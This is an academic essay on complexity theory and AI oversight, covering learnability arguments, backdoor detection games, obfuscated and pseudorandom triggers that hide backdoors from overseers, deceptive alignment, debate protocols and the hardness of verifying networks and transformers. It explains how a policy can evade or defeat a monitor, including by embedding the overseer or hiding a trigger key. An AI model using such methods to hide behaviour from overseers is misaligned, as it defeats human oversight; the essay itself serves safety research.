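Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious use of learning theory against AI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, and that any system built in the next few decades will therefore be at best a "decoy" of a human mind.

In the thought experiment, an engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviour. She must find a program, within some length limit, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. Several assumptions make her task easier. The data contain no errors, a suitable program is guaranteed to exist, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She also needs to succeed only with some non-negligible probability.

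The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of random examples, each an n-bit string with a one-bit label. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard.

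Suppose the engineer has an efficient learning method. The engineer could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, running the method several times, and testing each resulting program on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, the method will find a program that beats chance, and if no perfect program exists, every program will fail the test. The method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which is impossible under the usual assumption that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

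Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in how the proof uses the distribution D. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof the learning method has to work on whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A method that works on human data may fail on other distributions, in which case it does not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there is no contradiction. The proof does establish that no efficient method can learn from every distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample.

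Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it were sound, would also rule out learning tasks that are known to be feasible. The only mathematical property of D that it uses is that an efficient algorithm can sample from D. One could therefore replace human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, and conclude that learning to classify them is intractable, although neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The argument would apply equally to deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which requires hardly any learning.

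The hardness of a whole class of problems does not imply that a particular member is hard. SAT is NP-complete, but formulas with at most two variables per clause are easy. Human behaviour is likewise one particular source of data, and it has a great deal of structure. For example, recorded chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities that suit convolutional networks, the architecture behind the early success on ImageNet.

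Noiseless data and a free choice of method make the engineer's task easier than a real engineer's. But requiring her method to work for every efficiently sampleable distribution makes the task harder, possibly by far more than those concessions make it easier, so the result is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

Guerzhoy reports van Rooij's defence that the proof uses only distributions that an efficient algorithm can sample, not completely arbitrary ones. If human cognition is an efficient computation, its behaviour belongs to that class. But the class also includes the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which nobody can learn to predict, and belonging to it does not show which of its members human behaviour resembles.

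A better defence would start from the generality of human thought. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can take on any new problem and, with pen and paper, carry out any computation. Some human behaviour might then be as hard to predict as the output of an arbitrary program. Guerzhoy answers that pen-and-paper work leaves a record of intermediate steps, and that learning from such steps can be much easier, as it is for parity. If the data omit those steps, the problem may become hard for an uninteresting reason. For example, no one can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad (a random key as long as the message), but failing to predict them would not make a system less human-like in any sense that matters.

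The theorem measures success as an average over all situations, which also weakens this defence. If one situation in a hundred required an unpredictable computation, a learner that imitated humans perfectly in the others would still score at least 99%. Almost all human behaviour would have to be unpredictable to bring every efficient learner down to chance.

Van Rooij and colleagues respond to the evident abilities of current systems by saying that more rigorous tests expose their failures, and that the systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations. But a system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be highly accurate. If it errs on 1% of all 100-bit situations, it errs on about 10^28 of them. The theorem's standard is also very low. If 1% of the possible replies to each question are appropriate, a system that replies appropriately 2% of the time meets it. The theorem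 cannot settle whether a real system falls below this standard, which has to be measured.

Their objection to claims that human-level AI is inevitable is stronger. Anyone making such a claim needs a reason to believe that the search for a suitable program will succeed in a realistic time, and past progress alone does not prove that it will. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable, and does not claim to have shown that human-like behaviour is learnable.

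In his later taxonomy, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language, so he argues that if producing such organisms is intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument leaves out a possibility he raised against van Rooij and colleagues, that a problem can be intractable in general but easy in the case that arose in evolution.

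### Constructed and trained policies

Many impossibility proofs about overseers rely on a constructed policy that training might never produce. Suppose someone uses random inputs to train a new network to imitate the one from the introduction that encodes a logical formula. If a noticeable fraction of inputs satisfy the formula, an overseer can find one by testing random inputs. If only one in 2^100 does, the training data will almost certainly miss it, as they would miss one of Pérez-Guijarro's passwords. This kind of training therefore cannot teach the new network the formulas that make the overseer's task hard.

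Trained networks may still have rare failures. On inputs the training data don't cover, a network's behaviour depends on its architecture, its starting weights and chance variation in training, and it may misbehave for reasons unrelated to any formula. But the proof doesn't show how hard those failures are to find.

A proof based on a constructed policy needs a further argument that the policy could occur. A model might learn the policy step by step from its training data, as in the work of Huang and colleagues. This requires that someone, or the model itself, can write the policy out in learnable steps. The policy might also arrive in the input. A model that has learned to follow instructions or run code can carry out a program in its prompt, even if training would never have put that program into its weights. The overseer can then read the program too, but may not be able to tell what it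 does if it is obfuscated.

The simplest case is a saboteur who edits the weights directly. The policy then only has to be one that the network can express and the saboteur can construct efficiently. So a company that accepts models from strangers has more reason to worry about constructed policies than one that checks a model it trained itself on data it controlled.

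## When limiting policies to polynomial time strengthens an impossibility result

A limit on what every polynomial-time policy can do also applies to any smaller class, such as the polynomial-time policies that training can find. A proof that an overseer fails because some polynomial-time policy defeats it also holds for any larger class of policies, but it may not hold for the policies training can find, because training might never find the one that defeats the overseer.

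| Claim | Also holds for | May fail for |
|---|---|---|
| No efficient overseer handles every policy in class C | larger classes of policies that can efficiently encode C | smaller classes of policies |
| No policy in class C can do task T | smaller classes of policies | larger classes of policies |
| A guarantee holds for every policy in class C | smaller classes of policies | larger classes of policies |
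| No overseer in class V handles every policy in class C | smaller classes of overseers | larger classes of overseers |

### Why each claim carries the way it does

Suppose that no efficient overseer handles every policy in C, and let D be a larger class. An overseer that handled all of D would handle all of C, so D has no efficient overseer either. If D describes its policies in a different format, an overseer for C could translate each policy into that format and run D's overseer on the result, so an efficient overseer for D would still give an efficient one for C. The translation must not make the policies much longer, because an overseer's time limit grows with the length of the description it receives. If a circuit of 100 gates became a network of 2^100 neurons, D's overseer would have enough time to try every input.

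The introduction used such a translation to turn logical formulas into ReLU networks, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) does the same for a harder question about image classifiers. A backdoored classifier assigns every image containing a certain patch of pixels to a class the attacker chose. Given a region of the image and a target class, the overseer must decide whether some patch has this effect. In outline, a formula with two groups of variables, u and v, becomes a network that takes u from the region and v from the rest of the image, and outputs the target class when the formula is false. A patch works exactly when it encodes values of u that make the formula false for every v. The problem is complete for Σ₂P, which contains NP and consists of problems of the form "is there an x such that every y passes a certain efficient test?"

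Smaller classes of policies can be much easier to oversee. For example, if every network in a class ignores its input, one test run of a network shows everything it will do. A proof that overseers fail is therefore more useful when the policies it relies on are simple. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers a defender who can add a modification of limited length to a system. The modified system must still give the required answers to a list of harmless prompts, and it must not leak protected information on any prompt within a length limit. Designing such a defence is hard even for constant-depth threshold circuits with a depth-two formula at their core, like the "and" of several "or"s in the introduction. This kind of worst-case hardness therefore occurs well inside TC0 and doesn't depend on policies that compute for a long time.

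A claim that no policy in C can do a task carries in the opposite direction, from C to any smaller class contained in it. A policy outside C might still succeed. For instance, Fortnow's limit on predicting pseudorandom generators does not hold for policies with exponential time, which can try every seed. The most general results of this kind place no limit on computing power. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how many messages people and AI agents must exchange before they roughly agree on the value of each of a set of objectives. He proves his lower bound for agents with unlimited computing power, so it also holds for weaker agents in the same setting.

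A guarantee for every policy in C carries to smaller classes for the same reason, so the ideal guarantee covers every possible function. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describe one that does. Suppose the correct answers come from a linear function f in arithmetic modulo a large prime, and an untrusted model M agrees with f on at least five-sixths of all inputs. To find f(x), a user picks a random vector b and computes

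2M(x + b) − M(x + 2b).

Each of the two queries is a uniformly random input on its own, so M answers both correctly with probability at least 2/3, and the result is then exactly f(x). Repeating this with new values of b and taking the most common result makes the probability of error as small as the user wants. The guarantee holds regardless of how M works or how long its designer spent on it, but it relies on a strong assumption about the task. Whether natural language has any comparable structure is an open question.

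An impossibility result also depends on which overseers it covers. If no overseer in a class V handles every policy in C, no overseer in a subset of V does either, but a more powerful overseer outside V might. Limiting the overseer therefore always weakens the result, and each limit needs its own defence. Polynomial time is easy to defend, because an overseer that needed 2^n steps would be useless even for inputs of a few hundred bits. Tighter limits, such as less time than the policy uses, are harder to defend, because running times can differ polynomially between machine models and whether an overseer meets the limit can depend on the model chosen.

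Requiring the overseer to be uniform is harder to defend. An overseer may be a trained network, so a convincing impossibility proof should allow the overseer advice. This requires a stronger hardness assumption, as with Fortnow's theorem. Positive results can also allow advice. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many queries a judge must make to the transcript of a debate between two AI systems. It proves that the problems a judge can settle with a number of queries proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly (PSPACE with polynomial advice).

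### When the restriction is conservative

A modelling choice is conservative if it can only make the conclusion harder to prove, so the conclusion still holds when someone relaxes the choice. Limiting the policies to polynomial time is conservative for a claim that overseers fail.

Without the limit, it is too easy to prove that overseers can't always predict misbehavior. Consider a policy that treats its input as an instance of a problem that provably requires exponential time, solves it, and misbehaves if the answer is yes. No polynomial-time overseer can predict this for every input. The proof needs no hardness assumption, but the policy defeats the overseer only because it has far more time. Undecidability proofs give the policy an even greater advantage by letting it run forever. A polynomial-time policy has no such advantage, since the overseer can run it on any input. If overseers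 fail even against polynomial-time policies, they also fail against every larger class, so the restriction strengthens the result.

But the restriction is conservative only about the policies it excludes. Anyone applying the result to trained networks still has to show that those networks can include the hard policies, or efficient encodings of them.

When proving a capability limit or a guarantee, it is safer to define the class of policies broadly, because any policy left out could be the one that does the supposedly impossible task or breaks the guarantee. The class should therefore allow advice, random bits, and enough time for long chains of thought and for running code.

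A researcher who does not know exactly which policies are realistic can therefore use two classes. Capability limits and guarantees should cover a class that certainly includes every realistic policy, while proofs that overseers fail should draw their hard policies from a class that certainly includes only realistic ones. P/poly is a good choice for the first purpose. Whether it suits the second depends on how strong the evidence is that real systems can contain the particular circuits in the proof.

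### Detecting backdoors in different classes

The work of Christiano and colleagues on hidden triggers shows how much the class matters. They define a game for a class F of functions that map n-bit strings to a single bit:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f in F.
2. The game draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* in F, which must differ from f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs.
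4. With equal probability, the overseer receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, and has to work out which.

The overseer sees a complete description of the function. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some overseer wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

Because the trigger is random, the overseer has a chance of telling the original function from the altered one. If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, it could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the overseer would have no basis for preferring one to the other.

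For overseers with unlimited time, the answer depends on the VC dimension d of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. The best overseer wins with a probability between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these bounds are above one half. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, this probability is between 98.5% and 99.95%. The overseer in the proof learns several new functions from small random samples of the given function's behaviour. These samples probably miss the rare inputs where f* differs from f, so the learned functions tend to agree with f. The overseer raises the alarm if most of them disagree with the given function on the input in question.

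A companion essay, *backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, estimates a neural network's VC dimension as roughly its number of parameters. For GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, the lower bound is then above one half only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in ten trillion. According to the essay, such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, so a defence based on learning may work much better in practice.

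The results differ when the overseer has to be fast. A class is efficiently defendable if, for some polynomial p, an overseer can achieve confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ). A class is efficiently learnable, in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense, if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the overseer can use the same voting method with this fast learning algorithm.

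Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and follows the matching branch to a leaf that holds the answer. Nobody seems to know whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn polynomial-size decision trees from uniformly random examples. But an overseer can defend them on uniformly random inputs in the time it takes to evaluate one tree, by flagging every input that leads to an unusually deep leaf.

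Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−60. If the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs reach the same two leaves. The trees disagree on all of those inputs, so a + b must be at least 60. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more in either tree with probability at most 1,000 × 2^−30, or about one in a million. The trigger is a random input with respect to the original tree, so a is almost always below 30, and b is then above 30. An overseer that flags every input reaching depth 30 or more will rarely miss a trigger and rarely raise a false alarm.

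Efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size circuits under the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that have the same size and behave identically. The attacker can then choose a backdoored circuit that differs from the original only on the trigger, and no polynomial-time overseer does noticeably better than a coin flip. This result depends entirely on limiting the overseer's running time. Since ε is only 2^−n, an overseer with unlimited time would almost always win the same game.

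This impossibility also holds for any class that can efficiently encode polynomial-size circuits, including transformers that evaluate a stored circuit gate by gate in their chain of thought. Writing out each gate's value does not help the overseer in this game, because the overseer already has the circuit and could compute the values itself.

The impossibility result does not cover shallow circuits. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. These circuits include TC0, because ordinary gates can compute a majority vote in logarithmic depth. A proof that they are defendable would therefore also cover a single pass through a transformer, but a proof that they are not would leave TC0 open, since the hard circuits might need more than constant depth. If taking cube roots modulo a product of two large primes is hard, logarithmic-depth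 circuits are not efficiently learnable, so a defence cannot rely on learning them.

A defence that inspects the circuit's inner workings, like the one for decision trees, might still succeed. One idea is to check whether any gate receives a combination of inputs that would be very unlikely on random data. Thomas Read constructed a backdoored formula that evades this check. It differs from the original on only one of the 2^n inputs, yet every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no single gate receives anything unusual on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in a simpler equivalent form exposes the rare event, so the example does not rule out more sophisticated inspections.

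The question still appears to be open. Christiano and colleagues pose it again in the 2025 published version of their paper. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda on complexity theory also lists as unsolved the broader problem of finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The agenda suggests that backdoors might be easier to detect in a network that amounts to a small circuit calling on a few heuristic functions, because most encryption needs large circuits. Alam and Saalmann likewise describe a gap between the limited class of models where attackers can provably hide backdoors from someone who has the weights and the limited settings where defences provably work.

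### A partial repair for shallow networks

Pseudorandom functions extend part of the impossibility to TC0. Such a function F has a secret key, and no efficient algorithm without the key can tell its outputs from random strings. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed in the 1990s that TC0 contains pseudorandom functions under standard number-theoretic assumptions. A learner that could predict F on new inputs would break its pseudorandomness, so under these assumptions TC0 as a whole is not efficiently learnable, and the defence based on learning fails for it.

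A pseudorandom function F can also be used to hide a trigger. Suppose ordinary inputs are random strings, and a policy misbehaves whenever the second half of its input equals F of the first half. A circuit in TC0 can make this check. The triggers look like any other random strings to an overseer that screens inputs without knowing F's key, and test runs of the policy will almost never include one. More generally, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, 2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models, no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

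The repair is only partial, because an overseer that has the weights can read the key and run the same check. To defeat such an overseer, the attacker must hide the key in a circuit that is still shallow, and the proof for polynomial-size circuits does not show how to do that. The TC0 bound on a single pass also does not imply that transformers can compute every function in TC0.

### Whether training would produce the hard circuits

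Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when its inputs contain signs that it is in training and badly when they don't. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense, because researchers already find networks hard to reverse-engineer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) supports the distinction between constructed and trained policies in the case of backdoors that an attacker installs through training data, but its theorem covers only efficiently learnable classes.

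The positive results are also limited because they rely on the random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's triggers would depend on its own reasoning about whether it was in training. An overseer that learned a fresh copy of the model's behaviour might reproduce the deception, because a similar learning process produced it in the original model. So neither the impossibility for polynomial-size circuits nor the defence for learnable classes transfers directly to deceptive alignment.

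An overseer might do better if it knew how the policy was produced. In the construction for polynomial-size circuits, anyone who has the attacker's secret key can easily detect the trigger. Advice does not provide the overseer with this key, because advice depends only on the input length and the attacker chooses the key afterwards. If a company trained the model itself, the record of the training run could serve the same purpose as the key.

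Aaronson describes a question from Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center about how much of that record an overseer would need. Let x be the training data and random choices, and let f(x) be the trained model, which is much shorter than x. Some properties of the model may be easy to compute from x but hard from f(x) alone. Neyman asks whether there is always an efficiently computable digest of x, about as long as the model, that makes those properties easy to compute.

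Aaronson suggests a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. The "model" is the remainder of b^x after division by N, where N is the product of two large primes, p and q. Anyone who knows x can also compute the remainder of c^x for any other base c. A short digest of x would be enough for this, namely its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). But there is no obvious way to compute this digest, or any other that would suffice, without factoring N. An overseer might therefore have to keep the full training record even though a short digest would in principle be enough.

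### How much power to give the AI in a debate

Guarantees that depend on an AI system helping the overseer are more complicated. In a debate, limiting both debaters to polynomial time strengthens the theorem in one way, because the honest debater must be able to win with limited computation, but weakens it in another, because the theorem then covers only dishonest debaters with the same limit.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) allows both debaters unlimited computing power and limits only the judge. Suppose they debate how many primes there are below 2^n. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob points to a wrong one. They divide that half in the same way until a single number remains, which the judge tests for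 primality. When n is 200, the judge checks about 200 simple sums and runs one primality test. But to answer honestly, Alice needs the exact counts, and the best method the paper cites takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2^100 here.

Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve every problem in PSPACE. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* applies the same method to other oversight schemes. It assumes that the human judge can solve exactly the problems in P, that the models can be arbitrarily powerful, and that the human can consult them during training. Imitating a human then reaches only P, while debate reaches PSPACE. Market making, in which one model predicts what the human will conclude and another tries to change that prediction, reaches all problems solvable in exponential time. Debate with cross-examination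 reaches NEXP. If the model imitates a human who can consult the model itself and exchange pointers to texts of any length, the scheme reaches every decidable problem.

A commenter on Hubinger's essay objects that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so real models cannot play the optimal strategies. The commenter concludes that an argument about those strategies does not establish that real models are safe. Another commenter replies that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm converges given unlimited resources is reassuring.

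The objection is correct about what the theorems prove. They are guarantees about only the best policy in a class, and the best policy in a smaller class may behave differently. Limiting the debaters to polynomial time rules out an honest Alice who needs 2^100 steps, but it could leave a dishonest debater who makes a false claim that no polynomial-time opponent can refute.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They require the honest debater to run in polynomial time but prove that it wins even if its opponent has unlimited time. Both choices favor the opponent, so they can only make the theorem harder to prove.

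In one version, the debaters argue about the result of a computation that takes T steps and S cells of memory. The honest debater needs about T log T steps, the judge needs about S log T, and the number of questions for a human stays constant however long the computation is. For a million steps and 1,000 cells, ignoring constants, the debater needs about 20 million steps and the judge about 20,000. Human judgement is modelled as an oracle that either debater or the judge can query. The scheme needs two competing debaters because of this oracle. By a classical theorem, a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the theorem can fail when the computation involves an oracle.

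The main limitation is that the honest debater must be able to set out its reasoning in steps that a careful person could check, given enough time. Nayebi objects that this excludes many tasks that have an efficient strategy but no human-checkable transcript of polynomial length. A Go program, for example, may find an excellent move within a second, but a full proof that the move is best might have to cover an enormous number of possible games.

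Nayebi's objection narrows the guarantee but doesn't refute it. If the right answer has no transcript that people can check, the theorem provides no honest strategy, and a judge should not treat the outcome of the debate as verified. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could handle some of these tasks, but nobody can build such debaters.

Even when a short transcript exists, finding the flaw in a dishonest argument can be harder than making the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 partly to address this problem. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator judges how likely each is to be true. According to the UK AI Security Institute's agenda, the proof that a suitable estimator exists still relies on an exponential-time algorithm, and the estimator needs more computing power than the prover.

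## How the difficulty of verification depends on the model of the network

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether any input makes a policy produce a forbidden output. If policies can be arbitrary programs, no algorithm can answer this for all of them. If they are circuits that read n bits, the question is NP-complete. For transformers that read texts of any length, the difficulty depends on details such as how precisely the network adds numbers and how its attention breaks ties between equally good matches.

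### Policies that may run forever

Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine T and input I, whether T halts on I. An overseer that could check every program for forbidden outputs would contradict this. Given T and I, one can write a policy that ignores its own input, runs T on I, and produces a forbidden output if T halts. The policy is unsafe exactly when T halts on I, so the overseer's verdict would show whether T halts.

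Rice's theorem extends the argument to every property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. A program that never halts computes the function that is undefined everywhere. Suppose this function lacks the property and some other function g has it. The new policy runs T on I and then applies g to its own input. It computes g if T halts and the undefined function if T doesn't, so deciding whether the policy has the property would also decide whether T halts. If the undefined function has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

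*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a system that must block any program that would harm humans and allow any other. Its example program, HaltHarm, takes a machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then executes a harmful routine. Predicting whether HaltHarm will cause harm on a given input means solving the halting problem. HaltHarm is a single fixed program, so the difficulty comes from its unlimited running time, not from the variety of programs the overseer must handle.

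To connect the theorem to AI, they assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any Turing machine on any input. They acknowledge that many individual programs remain predictable and that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero. But they reject verification of restricted classes of programs, arguing that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not operate under those restrictions.

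The theorem is about prediction, but containment doesn't always require prediction. If all harm comes from one explicit operation, as in the proof, a monitor can run the program and stop it just before it performs that operation. Real harm isn't marked by an explicit operation, so the monitor's task is hard for reasons unrelated to halting.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more adversarial version of the undecidability argument. It describes a policy that contains a copy of the overseer and runs it on the policy's own code. The policy misbehaves on some input if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned", so the overseer is wrong either way. The policy needs enough time to run the whole overseer, and an unrestricted Turing machine always has enough.

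They then propose building AI only from operations that always finish. A network with a fixed number of layers qualifies, and an overseer can in principle settle the question by trying all 2^L inputs of L bits. This is usually hopeless in practice. GLM-4.5's vocabulary, for example, allows about 6 × 10^51 prompts of ten tokens.

Melo and colleagues propose a less demanding alternative, which is to check each output as it appears and replace any forbidden one with a harmless default. This makes every halting policy safe without having to verify the policy itself. It requires a judge that can recognise forbidden outputs, and they consider defining that judge the main practical difficulty.

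### A worked example of NP-completeness

Now suppose that the policy must finish within a polynomial number of steps and that its input has n bits. The overseer can check any one input by running the policy on it, so the question "is there a bad input?" is in NP. The difficulty is that there are 2^n possible inputs.

To prove that the question is NP-hard, one turns formulas into policies, as in the introduction. Consider the formula

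(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) and (x or z).

The policy reads three bits and has one ReLU for each clause:

h₁ = ReLU(1 − x − y)

h₂ = ReLU(x − z)

h₃ = ReLU(y + z − 1)

h₄ = ReLU(1 − x − z)

Each of the neurons h₁ to h₄ equals 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. A last neuron computes ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 1 only if every clause is true. Let 1 be the forbidden output. On the input 110, h₂ is 1 and the policy outputs 0. On 101, all four neurons are 0 and the policy outputs 1. The other six inputs each make some clause false, so 101 is the only bad input.

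Adding a fifth clause, (not x or y), adds a neuron that computes ReLU(x − y). This neuron is 1 on 101, so the new policy is safe on all eight inputs. Naming the input 101 is enough to show that the first policy is unsafe, but the second can be shown to be safe only by trying every input or giving an argument. One such argument is that the second and fourth clauses force z to be 1, the third then forces y to be 0, and the first forces x to be 1. The fifth then forces y to be 1, a contradiction.

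Nobody knows whether such an argument of polynomial length always exists for large formulas. If one always did, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The example has two variables per clause to keep the arithmetic short, but such formulas are easy to solve. The construction works the same way with three variables per clause, and SAT is then NP-complete. Finding a bad input is therefore NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is coNP-complete.

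The NP-completeness proof in *Reluplex* allows inputs to be real numbers. If x, y and z could all be 1/2, every clause neuron in the example would be 0, and the network would output 1 even for the formula with no solution. The proof therefore adds a few ReLUs to each input to rule out such values. One way is to compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, and to count an output as forbidden only if this distance is zero for every input.

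*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses the same idea to generate 96 test networks from formulas of different sizes. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that six problems about certifying ReLU networks are coNP-complete, including one about how steeply the output may change as the input changes.

The total number of input bits matters more than the number of inputs. The single input in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* stores one variable per base-4 digit, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. A formula with n variables therefore needs an input of about 2n bits. If a network's only input has 16 bits, an overseer can try all 65,536 values.

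### Small error rates

Yao proves coNP-completeness by a reduction from TAUTOLOGY, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. He constructs a policy that behaves safely on exactly the assignments that make the formula true, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is a tautology. He then extends the result to overseers that tolerate some errors, as long as the tolerated error rate is below the smallest nonzero error rate the policy could have.

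If inputs are n random bits, that smallest rate is 2^−n. This drops below one in a billion at n = 30, so the theorem doesn't cover a tolerance of one error in a billion for inputs of 30 bits or more, although Yao argues that this tolerance falls within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system. If an overseer can sample inputs as they will occur in use, about three billion tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. That takes a lot of computation, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially with n.

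Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that averages over random inputs are misleading, because a capable misaligned system would seek out edge cases. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But coNP-completeness also concerns the worst case over policies, and a system that seeks out unusual inputs is not necessarily one of the hard-to-check policies.

### Transformers that read texts of any length

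A polynomial time limit restricts how long a policy runs on each input, but not how long the input can be. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the problem of deciding whether some text makes a given transformer encoder output 1. An encoder reads the whole text and gives one answer without writing anything, so it always halts in polynomial time. They prove that the problem is still undecidable for some classes of encoders.

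The proof uses texts that record a Turing machine's run as a grid of symbols, with one row for each step. Comparing neighbouring cells is enough to check the run. The grid is a triangle in which each row is one cell longer than the row before, and the text lists the rows in order. If rows are numbered from 0, the cell directly below a cell in row i comes i + 1 places later in the text. An attention head can compute that place from the row number, and a feed-forward step can check the pair.

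With four layers, the encoder can check whether a text is a complete and correct record of a machine's halting run. The machine therefore halts if and only if some text makes the encoder output 1. The encoder never runs the machine, and checking any given record takes only polynomial time. Whether such a text exists is undecidable because no algorithm can calculate how long a record the overseer must consider.

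The encoder's position and row numbers grow with the text's length n, but about log n bits are enough to store them, so the question remains undecidable at logarithmic precision. If every number has a fixed number of bits, b, the position information must start to repeat or stop changing after at most about 2^b places. For encoders with periodic position information, Sälzer and colleagues prove that a very long text must contain stretches that one can delete without changing the output. So if any text makes such an encoder output 1, some text of at most exponential length does too. The question is therefore decidable and in NEXP, since a text of exponential length can serve as the witness.

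If the position information can follow any pattern, the question is still decidable at fixed precision, but it is NEXP-hard. This is a stronger result than NP-hardness because NEXP provably contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore decide the question, whether or not P equals NP.

An overseer that cares only about texts of up to n tokens can always answer the question by trying them all. Sälzer and colleagues prove that for the encoders in their undecidability proof, this bounded version is NP-complete if n is written as a row of n marks and NEXP-complete if n is written in binary. A limit of a million takes a million marks or 20 binary digits. The overseer has to search the same texts in both cases, but the complexity class changes because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem's description,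 which is exponentially shorter in binary.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, find an even higher complexity with unique hard attention, where each token attends only to the token with the best score, and ties go to either the first or the last of the tied tokens. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, which contains NEXP. The hardness holds even when every number has a fixed number of bits.

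The difficulty comes from small networks that accept only enormous texts. In one example, a text might begin "0000a#0001b#0010c#", and it must continue until the four-bit counter reaches 1111. The counter values are fixed, while the letters only have to obey rules about which may follow which. At each "#", the network checks that the counter is one higher than it was at the previous "#". An N-bit counter forces the text to have 2^N blocks, though the network's size is only polynomial in N.

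In the full proof, the counter restarts at zero many times, so the text forms a grid with 2^N columns and any number of rows. To compare a cell with the one above it, the network attends to the most recent block with the same counter value. The rows can then record the run of a machine that has 2^N tape cells and counts through all the numbers that fit on them, which takes at least 2^(2^N) rows. Ignoring some overhead, a seven-bit counter already allows about 3 × 10^38 rows.

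The difficulty of verification depends partly on whether tokens can look back to the most recent match. If tokens can see only what came before them and ties go to the earliest match instead, the question is in NEXP. The encoders behind Sälzer and colleagues' NEXP bound also cannot pick out the most recent match, because they attend to the whole text and average over ties.

It is unclear whether the EXPSPACE result applies to the softmax attention of real models. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) describes unique hard attention as an overapproximation of softmax transformers with fixed precision, meaning that it can express everything they can and possibly more. The hard cases might therefore be ones that these softmax transformers cannot express. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave this question to future work.

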